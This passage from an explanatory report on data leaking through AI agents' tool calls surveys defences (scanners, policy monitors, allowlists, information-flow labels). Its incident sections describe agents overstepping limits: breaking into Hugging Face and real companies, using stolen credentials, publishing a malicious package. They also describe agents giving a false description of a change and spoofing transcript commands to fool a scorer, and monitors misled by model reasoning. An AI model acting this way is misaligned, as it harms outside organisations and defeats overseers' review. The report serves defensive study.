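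During the attack, agents uploaded malicious datasets to Hugging Face and used credentials that were not theirs. They reached private database records and repositories and posted their findings to the message board. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) confirmed unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and reported no evidence of tampering with its public models. Hugging Face later counted more than 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* (2026).

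One agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository and gave it an inaccurate, innocuous description. METR asked an AI agent to analyse the transcript, but the resulting summary did not make clear that the behaviour was malicious and deceptive. A reader had to compare the description with the change itself to find the deception.

The agents also developed a way to make a transcript show one command while the system ran another. METR found clear signs of this in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. In one, the recorded command should have returned the word "REAL", but the result was "SPOOFTEST". All the examples METR found were small, obvious experiments. The tampering was aimed at an imagined scorer, and METR saw no reasoning about deceiving people in this way. METR could not rule out subtler tampering that it had missed.

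Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI did not realise until 20 July that its own agents were responsible, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026). The agents' actions had been recorded, but the volume of records made them very hard to review. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, and METR used roughly $400,000 worth of model access in six days, with AI agents doing most of the reading.

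### Claude models in real systems

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic searched its own cybersecurity tests for similar events. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations, and the company added a fourth incident in a longer assessment that September. The tests asked a model to break into a fictional target and find hidden information. The prompts described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. The prompts also did not specify which systems the model was allowed to attack.

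Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, expecting a fictional company to install it. The package stayed online for about an hour, and 15 outside systems ran it. Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security vendors who routinely scan new packages. One vendor's scanner leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter the vendor's live database. The harmful argument was the package's contents, so anyone reading the tool call's arguments would have seen hostile code being sent to a public registry. The model had written that uploading to the real PyPI would be wrong, but then convinced itself that the registry was simulated.

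Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. In the most aggressive of four runs, it downloaded users' email addresses, read their chat histories and deleted an account. The most important value to check was the target's web address. A reader with a list of permitted systems could have rejected the address immediately, but without the list, the name would have looked right.

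In the other two incidents, the models looked for other targets after losing access to their assigned ones. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into outside systems before it recognised a real company and stopped. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon the task, but a fault in the test software prevented it. The model then entered a third party's machine and read one person's private information.

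The Opus 4.6 incident took place in January 2026, but Anthropic did not find it until August. The first two affected organisations Anthropic reached had not detected the intrusions either.

Anthropic first described the incidents mainly as operational failures in which the models had reasonably mistaken the internet for part of the exercise. In a harsher assessment in September, it found that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue and had acted recklessly. When separate copies of Mythos 5 saw each tool result from the incident on its own, they judged 79% to be probable signs of a real system. During the original run, the model had clearly acknowledged such signs in only 1% of its actions.

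The same bias could mislead a reviewer who read the model's explanations. Anthropic tested a monitor that examines transcripts after the fact. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, which persuaded it that everything was simulated, and about half when that reasoning was removed. But for the research model, the monitor flagged nothing from the calls and results alone, and it caught the incident only because the model eventually wrote that it had harmed a real company. An attack on the wrong machine can look exactly like an attack on the right one, so even a careful reviewer may not be able to tell them apart from the text of a call.

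### Why these cases give no rate

Counting these cases is not a reliable way to estimate how often agents leak data. Invariant Labs, Radware and Koi sell protection against the kind of attack they describe, and researchers have more reason to publish an attack that works than one that fails. Companies decide which of their own incidents to disclose, and can disclose only those they find. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs but missed the fourth incident.

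The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review, which found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. This is reassuring about break-ins of that kind, but four in 481 million is not an incident rate for agents at work, because the collection mixed security tests with training environments and other internal logs. The search also looked for signs of internet access, so it would not have counted an email that disclosed too much to a customer. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the four incidents also exclude one from the UK AI Security Institute's own testing, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions after testers had deliberately given it internet access.

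Minor leaks are probably the most under-reported, because nobody files an incident report when a weather service learns which hospital a user visits. The published cases show how tool calls can leak data or cause damage, but they over-represent events dramatic enough for someone to investigate.

### The cases compared

"Real" in the table means that the call ran outside a demonstration, and "blocked" means that a check stopped it in real work.

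| Case | Argument that mattered | Where it went | What the user or operator saw | What a reader of the argument would have noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub MCP server (demonstration) | Text of a pull request | Public repository | Confirmation prompts, unless set to "Always Allow" | A salary and private projects in a change to a game |
| ShadowLeak (demonstration) | Web address | Attacker's server | No sign of the request | An unfamiliar domain and a value the task did not need |
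| postmark-mcp (real) | None; the tool added a recipient | Package developer's mailbox | An ordinary sent email | Nothing |
| GitHub token (real) | Uploaded data | Internal compute cluster | Not reported | A credential, if the call contained its text |
| Internal report (blocked) | Destination of the upload | Public code-sharing site | A question about what to do next | A public site in place of an internal drive |
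| Mass process kill (blocked) | Set of targets | About 2,000 pods | A safer alternative or a question | The number of targets |
| Hugging Face break-in (real) | Folder names, datasets and a false description | Shared package store and Hugging Face | OpenAI linked it to its agents on 20 July | Messages in place of package names; a description that did not match the change |
| Claude Mythos 5 (real) | Contents of a software package | PyPI | Nothing until a later review | Hostile code going to a public registry |
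| Claude Opus 4.7 (real) | Web address of the target | A real company | Nothing until a later review | A system outside the test, given a list of permitted ones |

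## Searching arguments for sensitive data

A GitHub token has a recognisable format, so software could have checked for one before the agent at Anthropic uploaded it to a compute cluster. Companies searched outgoing email and file transfers in this way long before they had agents, a practice called data-loss prevention (DLP). The US government's Committee on National Security Systems defines DLP in its 2015 glossary as the ability to identify, monitor and protect data at rest in storage, in use on someone's device, and in motion across a network. The definition includes inspecting the content and analysing the circumstances of a transfer, such as its timing and recipient.

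A single tool call can involve all three states of data. The support agent reads Dana's ticket from storage (at rest), works with it in its context (in use), and sends part of it by calling `send_email` (in motion).

Inspecting content works only if the company knows what it wants to find. Liu and Kuhn (2010), in *Data Loss Prevention*, advised organisations to work out what sensitive data they hold and how they control it. Some detectors need very little of this knowledge, while others need a copy of every record they protect.

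### Five kinds of detector

Suppose the support agent had written a worse email to Dana:

```json
"body": "Hello Dana, you reported a duplicate charge on 3 March. We refunded it on 5 March to card 4242 4242 4242 4242. Third disputed charge this year. Possible refund abuse, no further credits without approval."
```

The last two sentences come word for word from the billing team's internal note.

**Patterns** describe the format of a value, such as 13 to 16 digits with optional spaces for a card number. They require no knowledge of the company's customers, but many harmless numbers have the same format. A timestamp in milliseconds, for example, has 13 digits. A checksum removes most of these false matches. Card numbers end in a check digit that makes the whole number satisfy the Luhn formula. The formula doubles every second digit, moving left from the one next to the check digit, and subtracts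 9 from any result above 9. The sum of these results and the remaining digits, including the check digit, must be a multiple of 10.

Developers use the number in Dana's email to test payment systems. Its eight 4s become 8s and add up to 64, and its eight 2s stay the same and add 16. The total is 80, so the number passes. If the last digit were 3, the total would be 81 and the number would fail. About one in ten random numbers passes. US social security numbers have no check digit, so a pattern can only exclude combinations that the government never issues.

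**Exact matching** looks for the company's own records. The company puts each value it wants to protect into a standard form, without spaces or capital letters, and runs it through a hash function, which turns it into a fixed-length code. The scanner stores only these codes. It converts the values in an outgoing message the same way and checks for matches among the stored codes. If the company mixed a secret key into the hashing, someone who steals the codes can't recover the original values from them. Without a key, a thief could hash all billion possible nine-digit numbers and compare the results with the stolen codes.

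Palo Alto Networks' *What Is DLP (Data Loss Prevention)?* recommends exact matching when a company needs more accuracy than patterns provide. The scanner would ignore the test number in Dana's email, which belongs to nobody, but would catch her real card number if it were in the company's table. The name "Dana" alone would match too many people, so a sensible rule would require a full name together with something like an account number.

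A list can also help a scanner recognise acceptable values. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) describes a list of recipients, accounts, credentials and file references from earlier harmless runs. The list leaves out message bodies and web addresses because they change with every call. Such a list could cover the `to` argument, but the scanner would still have to search inside the `body` argument.

**Document fingerprints** detect copied passages. The scanner divides a protected document into overlapping runs of words and stores a hash of each. The billing note's 13 words form nine five-word runs, all of which appear in the email. If the agent had copied only the note's first sentence, one run would still match. The company has to fingerprint the note before the agent uses it, which is difficult if the billing team wrote it a minute earlier.

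**Planted markers** are invented values that no legitimate message should contain. The company could put a made-up reference number at the top of every internal note and search outgoing calls for it. A match would almost always mean that the agent had copied from a note. The GAP benchmark used planted personal data to recognise leaks in much the same way. But in the example, the agent copied only the note's sentences and not the text at the top, so this search would have missed the leak.

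**Trained classifiers** learn from examples. The company might train a model on several thousand internal notes and several thousand emails to customers so that it can tell them apart. The model scores each new text, and the company chooses the score at which the scanner stops a call. Trinity Cyber, a security company, describes classifiers as a way to catch violations that fixed rules miss. A classifier might recognise the billing note even after the agent had reworded it, but it might also stop a manager-approved email about repeated disputes because the two would sound alike.

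### Finding the text inside a call

A tool call can hold text in places that a simple search doesn't reach. The `send_email` call has three strings side by side, but a call that updates a customer database might have one argument containing a list of contacts, each with its own free-text notes. The scanner has to collect the strings from every level of this structure before it can search them.

Attachments are harder to scan because the call may contain only a file name. The scanner then needs permission to open the file and software to extract text from PDFs and spreadsheets, including text recognition for scanned pages. According to *Microsoft Purview Ignite 2026* (Hoitingh, 2026), Microsoft's data loss prevention (DLP) software does not yet scan files that users upload or link in prompts to its AI assistant, Copilot, although the company has announced a preview of this feature.

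Code can also refer to data without containing it. A database query may name a column of addresses without including any, so the scanner has to inspect the query's result before the agent can pass it on.

### Aegis

Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026), in *AEGIS*, describe an open-source scanner that sits between an agent and its tools. When the model writes a call, Aegis pauses the agent and processes the arguments in three steps:

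1. It collects the strings, going down 32 levels and stopping at 10,000 strings. If it has to stop early, it marks the call as suspicious.
2. It compares the strings with 22 patterns in seven categories. Most of these look for attacks on the tool, such as a query with a destructive second command. One covers 11 types of personal data and credentials, and another looks for more than five kilobytes of content going to an outside web address.
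3. It checks the call against the company's policies, then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review.

Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in its test set. Only two were exfiltration attempts, and no category tested the personal-data patterns, so the result gives little evidence about data leaks. Yuan and colleagues drew the attacks from documented techniques and warn that the rules may miss new variants.

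Of 500 harmless calls, Aegis wrongly flagged six (1.2%), all of them database queries with an "or" condition. This rate could be very different for an agent that mainly sends email. The card number pattern printed in the paper has no checksum test, so it would also match a timestamp in milliseconds. Aegis added 8.3 milliseconds to the median call and no more than 23.1 milliseconds to 99% of calls. These delays are small compared with a model's response time, which is often several seconds.

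In one of the paper's examples, Aegis allows a query for the names and email addresses of up to 50 customers and reports no risk signals. The query itself contains no personal data, and the check finishes before the database returns any.

### How Microsoft's DLP covers agents

Established DLP products are also adding support for agents. Microsoft Purview lets administrators include an agent in a DLP policy much as they would an employee. According to Microsoft's documentation for agents on its Agent 365 platform, Purview can block or audit exchanges between agents and people in Teams, in OneDrive or SharePoint, and by email. Microsoft lists agents' tool calls under auditing, which records activity, but not under DLP. A policy could therefore stop the support agent's email to Dana if it went through Microsoft's mail service, but the documented DLP coverage does not include an agent sending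 a hospital's address to an outside weather service.

Administrators also have to turn this protection on. Microsoft's *Configure agent-specific data protection controls* warns that policies written only for users and groups silently exclude agents. When Purview blocks something, the agent isn't notified, so its owner has to watch for alerts and work out how the block affected the rest of the task.

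Coverage also depends on the type of agent. Microsoft's *Map Purview capabilities to agent types* lists DLP for agents in Microsoft 365 Copilot and for agents registered with Entra, the company's identity service. Security Copilot agents get only data classification, which detects sensitive data but doesn't block it. Agents in Anthropic's Claude Enterprise get no information protection from Purview, although Purview can audit them.

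Microsoft (2026) announced in May that DLP would also check prompts to agents built in Foundry, its development platform. This can keep sensitive data out of an agent's context, but it doesn't check the arguments the agent then sends to its tools. In November, Microsoft (2026) reported that organisations had registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365 since May. It also announced new data protection for agents that run on employees' own computers. Hoitingh expects most of the features announced at the November conference to enter public preview in January 2027.

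### What matching misses

Exact matching and fingerprints work only if the sensitive text survives mostly intact. If the agent had told Dana, "You have disputed several charges lately", the sentence would share no run of five words with the billing note. A value the agent calculates, such as the total of a customer's disputed charges, may not appear in any record. Connecting it to its source requires tracing how the agent produced it. Companies also tag files with sensitivity labels such as "confidential", but Microsoft warns that new content from an Agent 365 agent does not inherit its sources' labels, so a summary of a confidential file can start out unlabeled.

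Some sensitive facts have no fixed form. Li and Xu asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.3-70B to email the user's manager about a day off. All three mentioned the user's "severe anxiety and panic attacks since the layoffs". A pattern for card numbers cannot find that phrase, though a classifier might. The cancer hospital in their weather example is harder to catch, because its name and address are public and become sensitive only through their connection to the user.

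Li and Xu also ran several scanners on 73 tool calls from invented scenarios rich in personal data. The open-source tool Presidio flagged an average of 4.70 sensitive items per call, Google Cloud DLP flagged 4.42 and AWS Comprehend flagged 3.30. Li and Xu's own patterns flagged 6.30, or 8.56 with an added model that recognises names and other entities. The comparison favours their system because they wrote the scenarios and chose the categories. A higher count also doesn't show that the extra detections were correct.

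The patterns found only 43.5% of direct identifiers, a category that includes email addresses, phone numbers and social security numbers. Adding the entity model raised recall to 73.9%. A scan that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that a call contains no personal data, even of the most familiar kinds.

### When the task needs the sensitive value

A scanner can correctly identify personal data that the agent has good reason to send. In an example from the Aegis paper, a support agent calls `send_email` with a customer's social security number and card number in the body. Aegis reports three items of personal data and holds the call for review (the caption describes the call as allowed, but the printed response is "pending"). The third item is an email address, and the only one in the call is the recipient's, which the agent has to include to send the email.

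Every email needs a recipient, so a rule that held any message containing an address would hold every email. The company could exempt the `to` field, but then the scanner would miss an email to the wrong Dana. The right and wrong addresses have the same format, so telling them apart requires knowing which recipient is authorised.

Some systems redact the sensitive value and send the rest of the call instead of blocking it entirely. Code in the Aegis paper replaces each match with a label such as `[REDACTED:EMAIL]`. This would work well for the card number in `body`, because Dana can understand the message without it. If the same code replaced her address in `to`, the mail server could not deliver the message.

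Li and Xu's system has more options. It can delete an optional field, replace a street address with a city, shorten a value, or substitute an invented value in the correct format. But a rewritten call can fit the schema and still fail at its task. When Li and Xu ran 20 tasks with simulated tools, 16 gave equivalent results after rewriting. In the other four, all map requests, the system had removed an address that the map service needed.

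A substituted value can hide the failure. If the system replaced Dana's address with a valid placeholder, the mail server might accept the message and the agent might report success, but Dana would receive nothing. Li and Xu's system avoids this problem by flagging email fields for review. An agent needs to know when software has changed its call, or it will choose its next steps as if the original call had gone through.

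Redacting free text requires judging each item in it. The basic version of Li and Xu's system treated the whole email body as necessary because the tool required one, so it left the body unchanged. They then added a step in which GPT-4o classified each sensitive item the scanner found as necessary or unnecessary for the task. The system removed every item classified as unnecessary from 14 email calls and seven other messages, and it correctly kept the addresses in map requests. The added step had a median delay of about 800 milliseconds, compared with 1.77 milliseconds for the basic version. Li and Xu report a 100% reduction in privacy cost for the 21 messages, but this figure excludes anything the scanner missed and depends on GPT-4o's classifications.

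## Deciding whether this data may go to this recipient for this purpose

Redaction depends on what the recipient should know, which a scanner cannot learn from the sensitive text alone. Suppose the support agent writes one email body, containing the refund date and the billing team's note about possible refund abuse, and sends it to three addresses:

| `to` | Who reads it | May the note go there? |
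|---|---|---|
| `dana.reyes@example.com` | The customer | No, but the refund date may |
| `billing@company.example` | The team that wrote the note | Yes |
| `offers@agency.example` | An outside marketing agency | No, and the refund date may not either |

A scanner that reads only the body would give the same result for all three emails.

The agent needs three separate permissions to email the note. It may read the note, because the note is part of the ticket, and it may use `send_email`. It also needs permission to send the note in `body` to the specific address in `to`.

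### Contextual integrity

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, contextual integrity, helps to define the third permission. Under this theory, each setting, such as a clinic, a shop or a family, has norms about who may tell what to whom, and a disclosure violates privacy when it breaks them. Five features describe a flow of information: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the condition under which the sender may pass it on.

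In the email to Dana, the company is the sender, and Dana is both the recipient and the subject. The refund date is a type of information customers expect to receive, and the condition for sending it is that she asked about her own complaint. If the agent picks the wrong Dana, only the recipient changes, but a stranger learns about someone else's finances.

The billing note fits the theory less well. Telling Dana what the company suspects about her hardly violates her privacy, since she is the subject. But the company has its own reasons to keep the note internal, so it has to add a rule for that.

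Researchers have asked language models to apply these norms directly. *Privacy Awareness for Information-Sharing Assistants* (Ghalebikesabi et al., 2025) introduces a form-filling benchmark built from human judgements about common web forms, and reports strong results from prompting leading models to reason in terms of contextual integrity. Filling in a form resembles writing a tool call because both have named fields. PrivacyChecker, described in Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI*, has a model extract each flow of information and judge it separately. Developers can put this check in the agent's system prompt, build it into particular tools, or run it as a gate before the agent acts.

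### The Claw study

A company that wants ordinary software to enforce such norms needs an exact definition of a violation. In *The Claws in Plain Sight*, Dong and colleagues define one roughly as follows:

```
violation = in_context(datum)
            and appears_in(datum, field)
            and not allow(source, datum, purpose, recipient, field)
```

The first two conditions are met when the model had the value and wrote it into the field. The third depends on a policy that someone other than the model has set. The policy would forbid copying the billing note from the ticket into `body` when the recipient is Dana and the purpose is to answer the customer. It would allow the same note in the same field if the recipient were the billing team and the purpose were an internal review.

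Dong and colleagues tested how often models break such a policy when something in their context urges them to. In each session, they gave the model an invented person's age, gender, income bracket and occupation, and asked it to write a tool call to draft a product offer. The policy let the model read these four values but not send them. The tool had fields for all four, and in most sessions an untrusted memo presented them as required. They tested six levels of pressure, from empty fields with no memo to a claimed override by a compliance manager.

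The policy had four levels of strictness. At the lowest, the model saw no rule, though the scoring still treated the values as prohibited. The second was an instruction to minimise data, and the third listed the four prohibited values. The strictest also specified that the prohibition applied to this purpose and destination, and that the policy overrode any memo. Each of five model configurations received all 24 combinations once, giving 120 sessions. The table shows how many of the six sessions in each cell leaked at least one value.

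| Model | No stated rule | Minimise data | Named values prohibited | Prohibited for this purpose and destination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 6 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 6 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| All models | 66.7% | 60.0% | 46.7% | 26.7% |

In total, 60 sessions leaked, including 40 of the 90 in which the model had seen a restriction. Leaking sessions disclosed an average of 3.25 of the four values.

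The strictest wording worked in every session for both DeepSeek models but hardly changed the result for Sonnet 4.6. A company that tested its prompt only on DeepSeek could have drawn the wrong conclusion about Claude. But each cell has only six sessions, so a single session changes a rate by almost 17 percentage points, and the table is not a sound basis for ranking the models. Haiku's low total is also partly an artefact, because the software could recover arguments from only 14 of its 24 responses and counted the rest as not leaking.

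All sessions used one invented task. The software captured each call without running it, so no data reached an outside recipient. The figures show that models will write prohibited values into arguments under pressure, but they don't measure how often deployed agents leak data.

### What the model wrote around the call

Dong and colleagues also checked whether the text of a response would have revealed the leak. They searched for three kinds of wording: references to authority and requirements that didn't acknowledge a conflict, mentions of the prohibition combined with hesitation or a claim of necessity, and explicit exceptions to the policy.

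The two DeepSeek models leaked in 26 sessions and never used either of the last two kinds in them. Haiku used the first kind more often than any other model (in 37.5% of sessions) and leaked the least. Sonnet 4.6 often discussed the conflict openly and leaked the most. A monitor that searched only for these phrases would have missed many leaks and flagged harmless calls, while a search of the arguments would have found every copied value.

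A model can also use a prohibited value without copying it. If an agent offers luxury products only to people with high incomes, the offer reveals the income. Dong and colleagues tested for this by setting a person's income to $75,000, $175,000 or $275,000 and keeping everything else the same. The two DeepSeek models wrote 60 calls in this test and chose the standard product tier in all of them.

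The full text of the calls would have suggested the opposite, since the arguments differed in 58 of 60 comparisons between different incomes. But they also differed in all 120 comparisons between repeated runs with the same income, because the models worded their free text differently each time. Anyone looking for indirect leaks has to measure this ordinary variation first.

As a control, the researchers allowed the models to match the tier to the income, and both did so in all 30 calls, so the test could have detected this kind of influence. The null result covers only two models, one value and a few fields, so it can't rule out indirect leaks elsewhere.

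### The proposed monitor

To enforce the policy, Dong and colleagues propose a reference monitor that checks each call before the tool runs. The monitor takes the destination and permitted fields from the tool's registration, the purpose from the active task, and each value's source and permissions from labels attached to the context. It ignores statements in the model's output or in retrieved documents about what is allowed. If a call needs a person's approval, the approval covers only that exact call, and changing any argument cancels the approval.

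The monitor checks for exact copies of protected values, planted markers, and results of calculations the company registered in advance. For example, if the company registers the rule that assigns an income of $175,000 to the "premium" tier and allows the tier to be used only for financing, the monitor blocks a marketing call that contains "premium". It would not detect a paraphrase of the billing note.

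The evidence for the monitor is very limited. Dong and colleagues replayed prepared, fully labelled calls from 12 existing sessions against a local program that stood in for the tool. The monitor blocked all 12 prohibited calls in one check, and in the other it blocked nine prohibited calls and let three authorised ones through. Because the rules are deterministic, these results confirm that the code follows them. They don't show how many leaks the monitor would catch in calls that models write freely, or how much legitimate work it would stop.

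### Deciding value by value

Fu and Fu tested a related design, ArguShield, much more thoroughly. It sits between the agent and the tool and decides separately on each value in a call, based on where the value came from, whether the task needs it and whether this tool should receive it. It sends values that pass all three checks. If a value might help but comes from the user's profile or an earlier conversation, ArguShield holds it back until the user agrees. It removes values that have no reliable source or that this tool should not receive.

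On Fu and Fu's invented tasks, ArguShield reduced the rate of unauthorised silent release from about 0.8 to 0.09 for everyday tasks and 0.06 for those with stricter limits. The agents still completed 97% of tasks when the simulated user approved every request, and 93% when the user refused them all.

A privacy instruction in the prompt prevented at least as many unauthorised releases, but the agents also left out values the tools needed and completed only 48% to 87% of tasks, depending on the model and the task set. Li and Xu found that instructions helped less in their tests on older models. The share of calls with unnecessary private data fell from 81.5% to 36.0% for GPT-4o, but only from 81.0% to 76.2% for Llama-3.3-70B.

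Fu and Fu also removed ArguShield's three checks one at a time. Unauthorised release rose most when they removed the check on the recipient. Removing the check on the task made little difference to leaks but led to more unnecessary questions.

ArguShield's remaining mistakes mostly involved low-consequence values, such as preferences and scheduling details. On everyday tasks, it released 55% of the low-consequence values it should have withheld, but only 2% of the medical, financial and similarly serious ones.

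ArguShield's results may not carry over to ordinary use, because it used each task's success criteria to decide what the task needed, and users rarely supply such criteria. The results did hold up reasonably well on 123 tasks from AgentDAM, a benchmark that other researchers had built. The rate of unauthorised release there fell from 0.746 to 0.128, and task completion fell from 96.7% to 93.5%.

### Tools that request too much

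A tool's design affects how much an agent discloses. Shayesteh and Wilson argue that loosely constrained free-text fields may lead models to overshare, and optional fields can have a similar effect. *SilentProbe* (2026), a study of how agents' calls to live services fail, gave models a tool with 20 fields for tasks that needed three. The models filled 5.4 fields on average and as many as 17, including some whose values they could not have known. When the schema contained only the three relevant fields, the average was 3.0.

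The improvement is partly automatic, since a model cannot fill a field that doesn't exist. This is also why a short schema is effective. The study did not measure whether the extra fields contained private data.

The tool's provider usually writes the schema, and some providers want more data than they need. Li and Xu's system can read annotations that specify the minimum data a tool requires. A provider could defeat this by marking every field as necessary, so the system flags such schemas as suspicious.

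In *ContextLeak*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied malicious tools that get an agent to choose them and pass them its context. The arguments contained the user's request, the conversation history or the list of installed tools, which the malicious tool could have forwarded. In simulated tests on six models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemma 4, agents chose the malicious tool 56% to 85% of the time. Claude Code, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose it in 22 of 100 cases, and the arguments it then passed closely matched the targeted context.

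Four detectors that examined the tools' names and descriptions missed 97% to 100% of the malicious tools. A record of the arguments would have shown a tool receiving much of the agent's context without needing it. Jia and colleagues suggest checking arguments as a defence, but warn that strict filtering would interfere with legitimate tools that need some of the same context. For example, a translation tool may need an entire conversation that a weather tool has no use for. A filter that checks only the text would treat both calls the same way, so the policy has to specify what each tool may receive.

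Li and Xu's privacy score is one way to take the recipient into account. For each sensitive item the tool doesn't need, the system multiplies a sensitivity from 1 to 4 by an exposure weight, and adds the results. The weight is 0.2 for a tool on the user's own device, 0.5 for a remote service from the same provider, 0.8 for an outside company under a data-processing contract and 1.0 for one without such a contract. In the example of the weather near an oncologist, the hospital's name has a sensitivity of 4 and its street address and postcode 3 each, so sending them to an outside service with no contract scores 10. Sending them to a tool on the user's device would score 2. These weights are rough judgements, and a low score doesn't mean anyone authorised the disclosure.

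### Checks on the destination

The simplest policy on recipients is an allowlist, a list of the destinations an agent may use. For ticket 4182, the list could contain only the address on file. That would block an email to the wrong Dana without analyzing the body, but it would still let the agent send the billing note to the right Dana.

Longer lists of approved websites are less precise, because one website can host many destinations. Developers' agents ordinarily send code to GitHub, but in Invariant Labs' demonstration an agent published a user's salary in a public repository there. A rule that approved all of GitHub would have allowed this.

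In August 2026, Anthropic described a more specific check in Claude Code. Before the agent uploads code to a repository or opens a pull request, the permission system looks up whether the destination is public, private or trusted. Separate rules cover where secrets and other confidential information may go. An upload that is routine for the team's private repository can therefore count as exfiltration if it goes to a public one.

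Anthropic added this information after Apollo Research, an AI safety company, found attacks that the permission system missed. Anthropic also gave the system data-handling rules and information about the state of the user's code. The system then missed 7% of Apollo's attacks, down from 12%. Anthropic did not report the effect of the repository check alone. The attacks were synthetic, so these rates don't apply to ordinary use.

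Web addresses need a different check because the address can contain the data, as it did in ShadowLeak. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safse when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains why a list of trusted sites is not enough. Many legitimate sites redirect visitors, so a link to a trusted site may lead to an untrusted one. A strict list also produces frequent warnings, which people learn to click through.

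OpenAI instead checks the exact URL against an index of public web pages, built by a crawler that has no access to users' conversations or accounts. If the URL was already public, it is unlikely to contain something from this user's inbox, and the agent may open it automatically. Otherwise, the agent has to look for another source or the user sees a warning that the link may include information from the conversation. A URL containing an employee's name and home address, like the one in ShadowLeak, would be very unlikely to appear in the index.

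According to OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection*, the check now covers searches and page visits in Deep Research, the feature that ShadowLeak targeted. It also covers Atlas, OpenAI's web browser.

This check's major advantage is that nobody has to decide which websites are trustworthy or recognise private data in an address. However, a harmless page will also trigger a warning if the crawler has never seen it, as with a newly created link to a shared document. OpenAI gives no false-positive or false-negative rates. The guarantee covers only data leaking through the address when an agent fetches a page. It doesn't cover the body of an email or whether the page is safe to read.

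### Who writes the policy?

The most serious practical objection to all these checks except the link index is that someone has to decide which flows to allow. A company with 50 tools, 20 types of data and 10 purposes has 10,000 combinations before counting individual recipients or fields. It can't derive these decisions automatically from its existing privacy policy, because the policy is written in ordinary language. Zheng and colleagues (2026) list translating such policies into precise, machine-checkable rules as one of the main challenges in auditing agents.

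People also loosen rules they get tired of. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written their own rules to approve shell commands in advance, according to Anthropic. Many of these rules allowed practically any command. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. These rules concern commands rather than data, but people would probably also loosen a policy that kept stopping legitimate emails.

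Wu, Yang and colleagues, in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, propose studying what influences people's permission decisions and training a model to predict them. This could work well for someone's own calendar or address. It is less suitable for the support agent, because the employee using it has no authority to give away Dana's data, even if the model predicts the employee's choices correctly.

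Defaults can also reduce the work. When a schema has no annotations, Li and Xu's system treats required fields as necessary and optional ones as unnecessary. On 25 real MCP schemas without annotations, this default still reduced the privacy score by 79.0%. But it helps little with `body`, because that field is required.

The company could start with a few rules about serious harm, such as never sending internal notes to customers, and hold anything unusual for a person to review. It doesn't need to cover all 10,000 combinations at once. Leaving the policy unwritten is also risky, because the model then decides what to send. In the Claw study, models given no rule disclosed prohibited values in two-thirds of sessions.

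Purposes are harder to specify than recipients. When an employee opens a customer's support ticket, the application can record that the purpose is to answer that customer. A general assistant that handles a person's email, travel and medical appointments in one conversation has no such record. If the model generates the description of the purpose, text that an attacker planted in its input can influence that description, and the policy would then check the tool call against a purpose the attacker helped choose.

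## Tracking where the values in an argument came from

If an attacker's text can influence the purpose that a policy checks, the policy also needs facts that the text cannot change, such as where a value came from. The support agent's software can record whether an address came from the company's ticket record or from a web page, even if the two addresses look alike. Information-flow control labels each value with its source, carries the label along when software copies or combines values, and checks it before a value leaves the system.

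### Labels and how they combine

Dorothy Denning set out the mathematics of these labels in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976). The labels form a lattice, meaning some are stricter than others and any two have a combined label, the least strict one that is at least as strict as both. A value computed from two others gets their combined label. The system refuses a call if an argument's label is stricter than the destination is allowed to receive.

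Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, attach two kinds of label to the values an agent handles. A confidentiality label lists who may learn a value, and an integrity label lists who may have influenced it. When two values combine, the software takes the intersection of their lists of readers, because only people allowed to read both values may read the result. It takes the union of their lists of writers, because anyone who influenced either value may have influenced the result. A simpler integrity label is either trusted or untrusted, and combining any untrusted value with others makes the result untrusted.

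Suppose the support agent puts both the refund date and the billing team's note in an email:

```
readers(refund date)  = {support, billing, Dana}
readers(billing note) = {support, billing}
readers(body)         = {support, billing}
```

Dana is not an allowed reader of `body`, so the system refuses to send it to her, but it would send the same text to the billing team. Rewording the note would defeat a document fingerprint, but it would not change this result, because the label depends on what went into the text and not on the wording.

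Integrity labels can catch an untrusted recipient that a confidentiality check would miss. Suppose the agent sends a public troubleshooting guide to an address it found on a web page. The confidentiality check passes because anyone may read the guide. But whoever edited the page could have chosen the address, and could be using the company's mail server to contact strangers. An integrity rule for `send_email` would refuse the call because the value in `to` is untrusted.

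The rule can differ between arguments. In an example from Costa and colleagues, the recipient of a message must be trusted, but the message text may depend on untrusted sources. The support agent needs this exception because any summary of a complaint depends on what a stranger wrote.

Neither rule is enough on its own. With only the confidentiality rule, planted text could still make the agent send emails, though only to people allowed to read them. The agent could also disclose a secret by mistake if it had only the integrity rule, as long as no untrusted text had influenced the call.

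### Why a cautious tracker labels everything

In ordinary software, a tracker can follow a value from one operation to the next, but in a language model, any part of the context may influence any word of the output, and nobody can reliably determine which parts did. A cautious tracker therefore gives each output the combined label of everything in the context.

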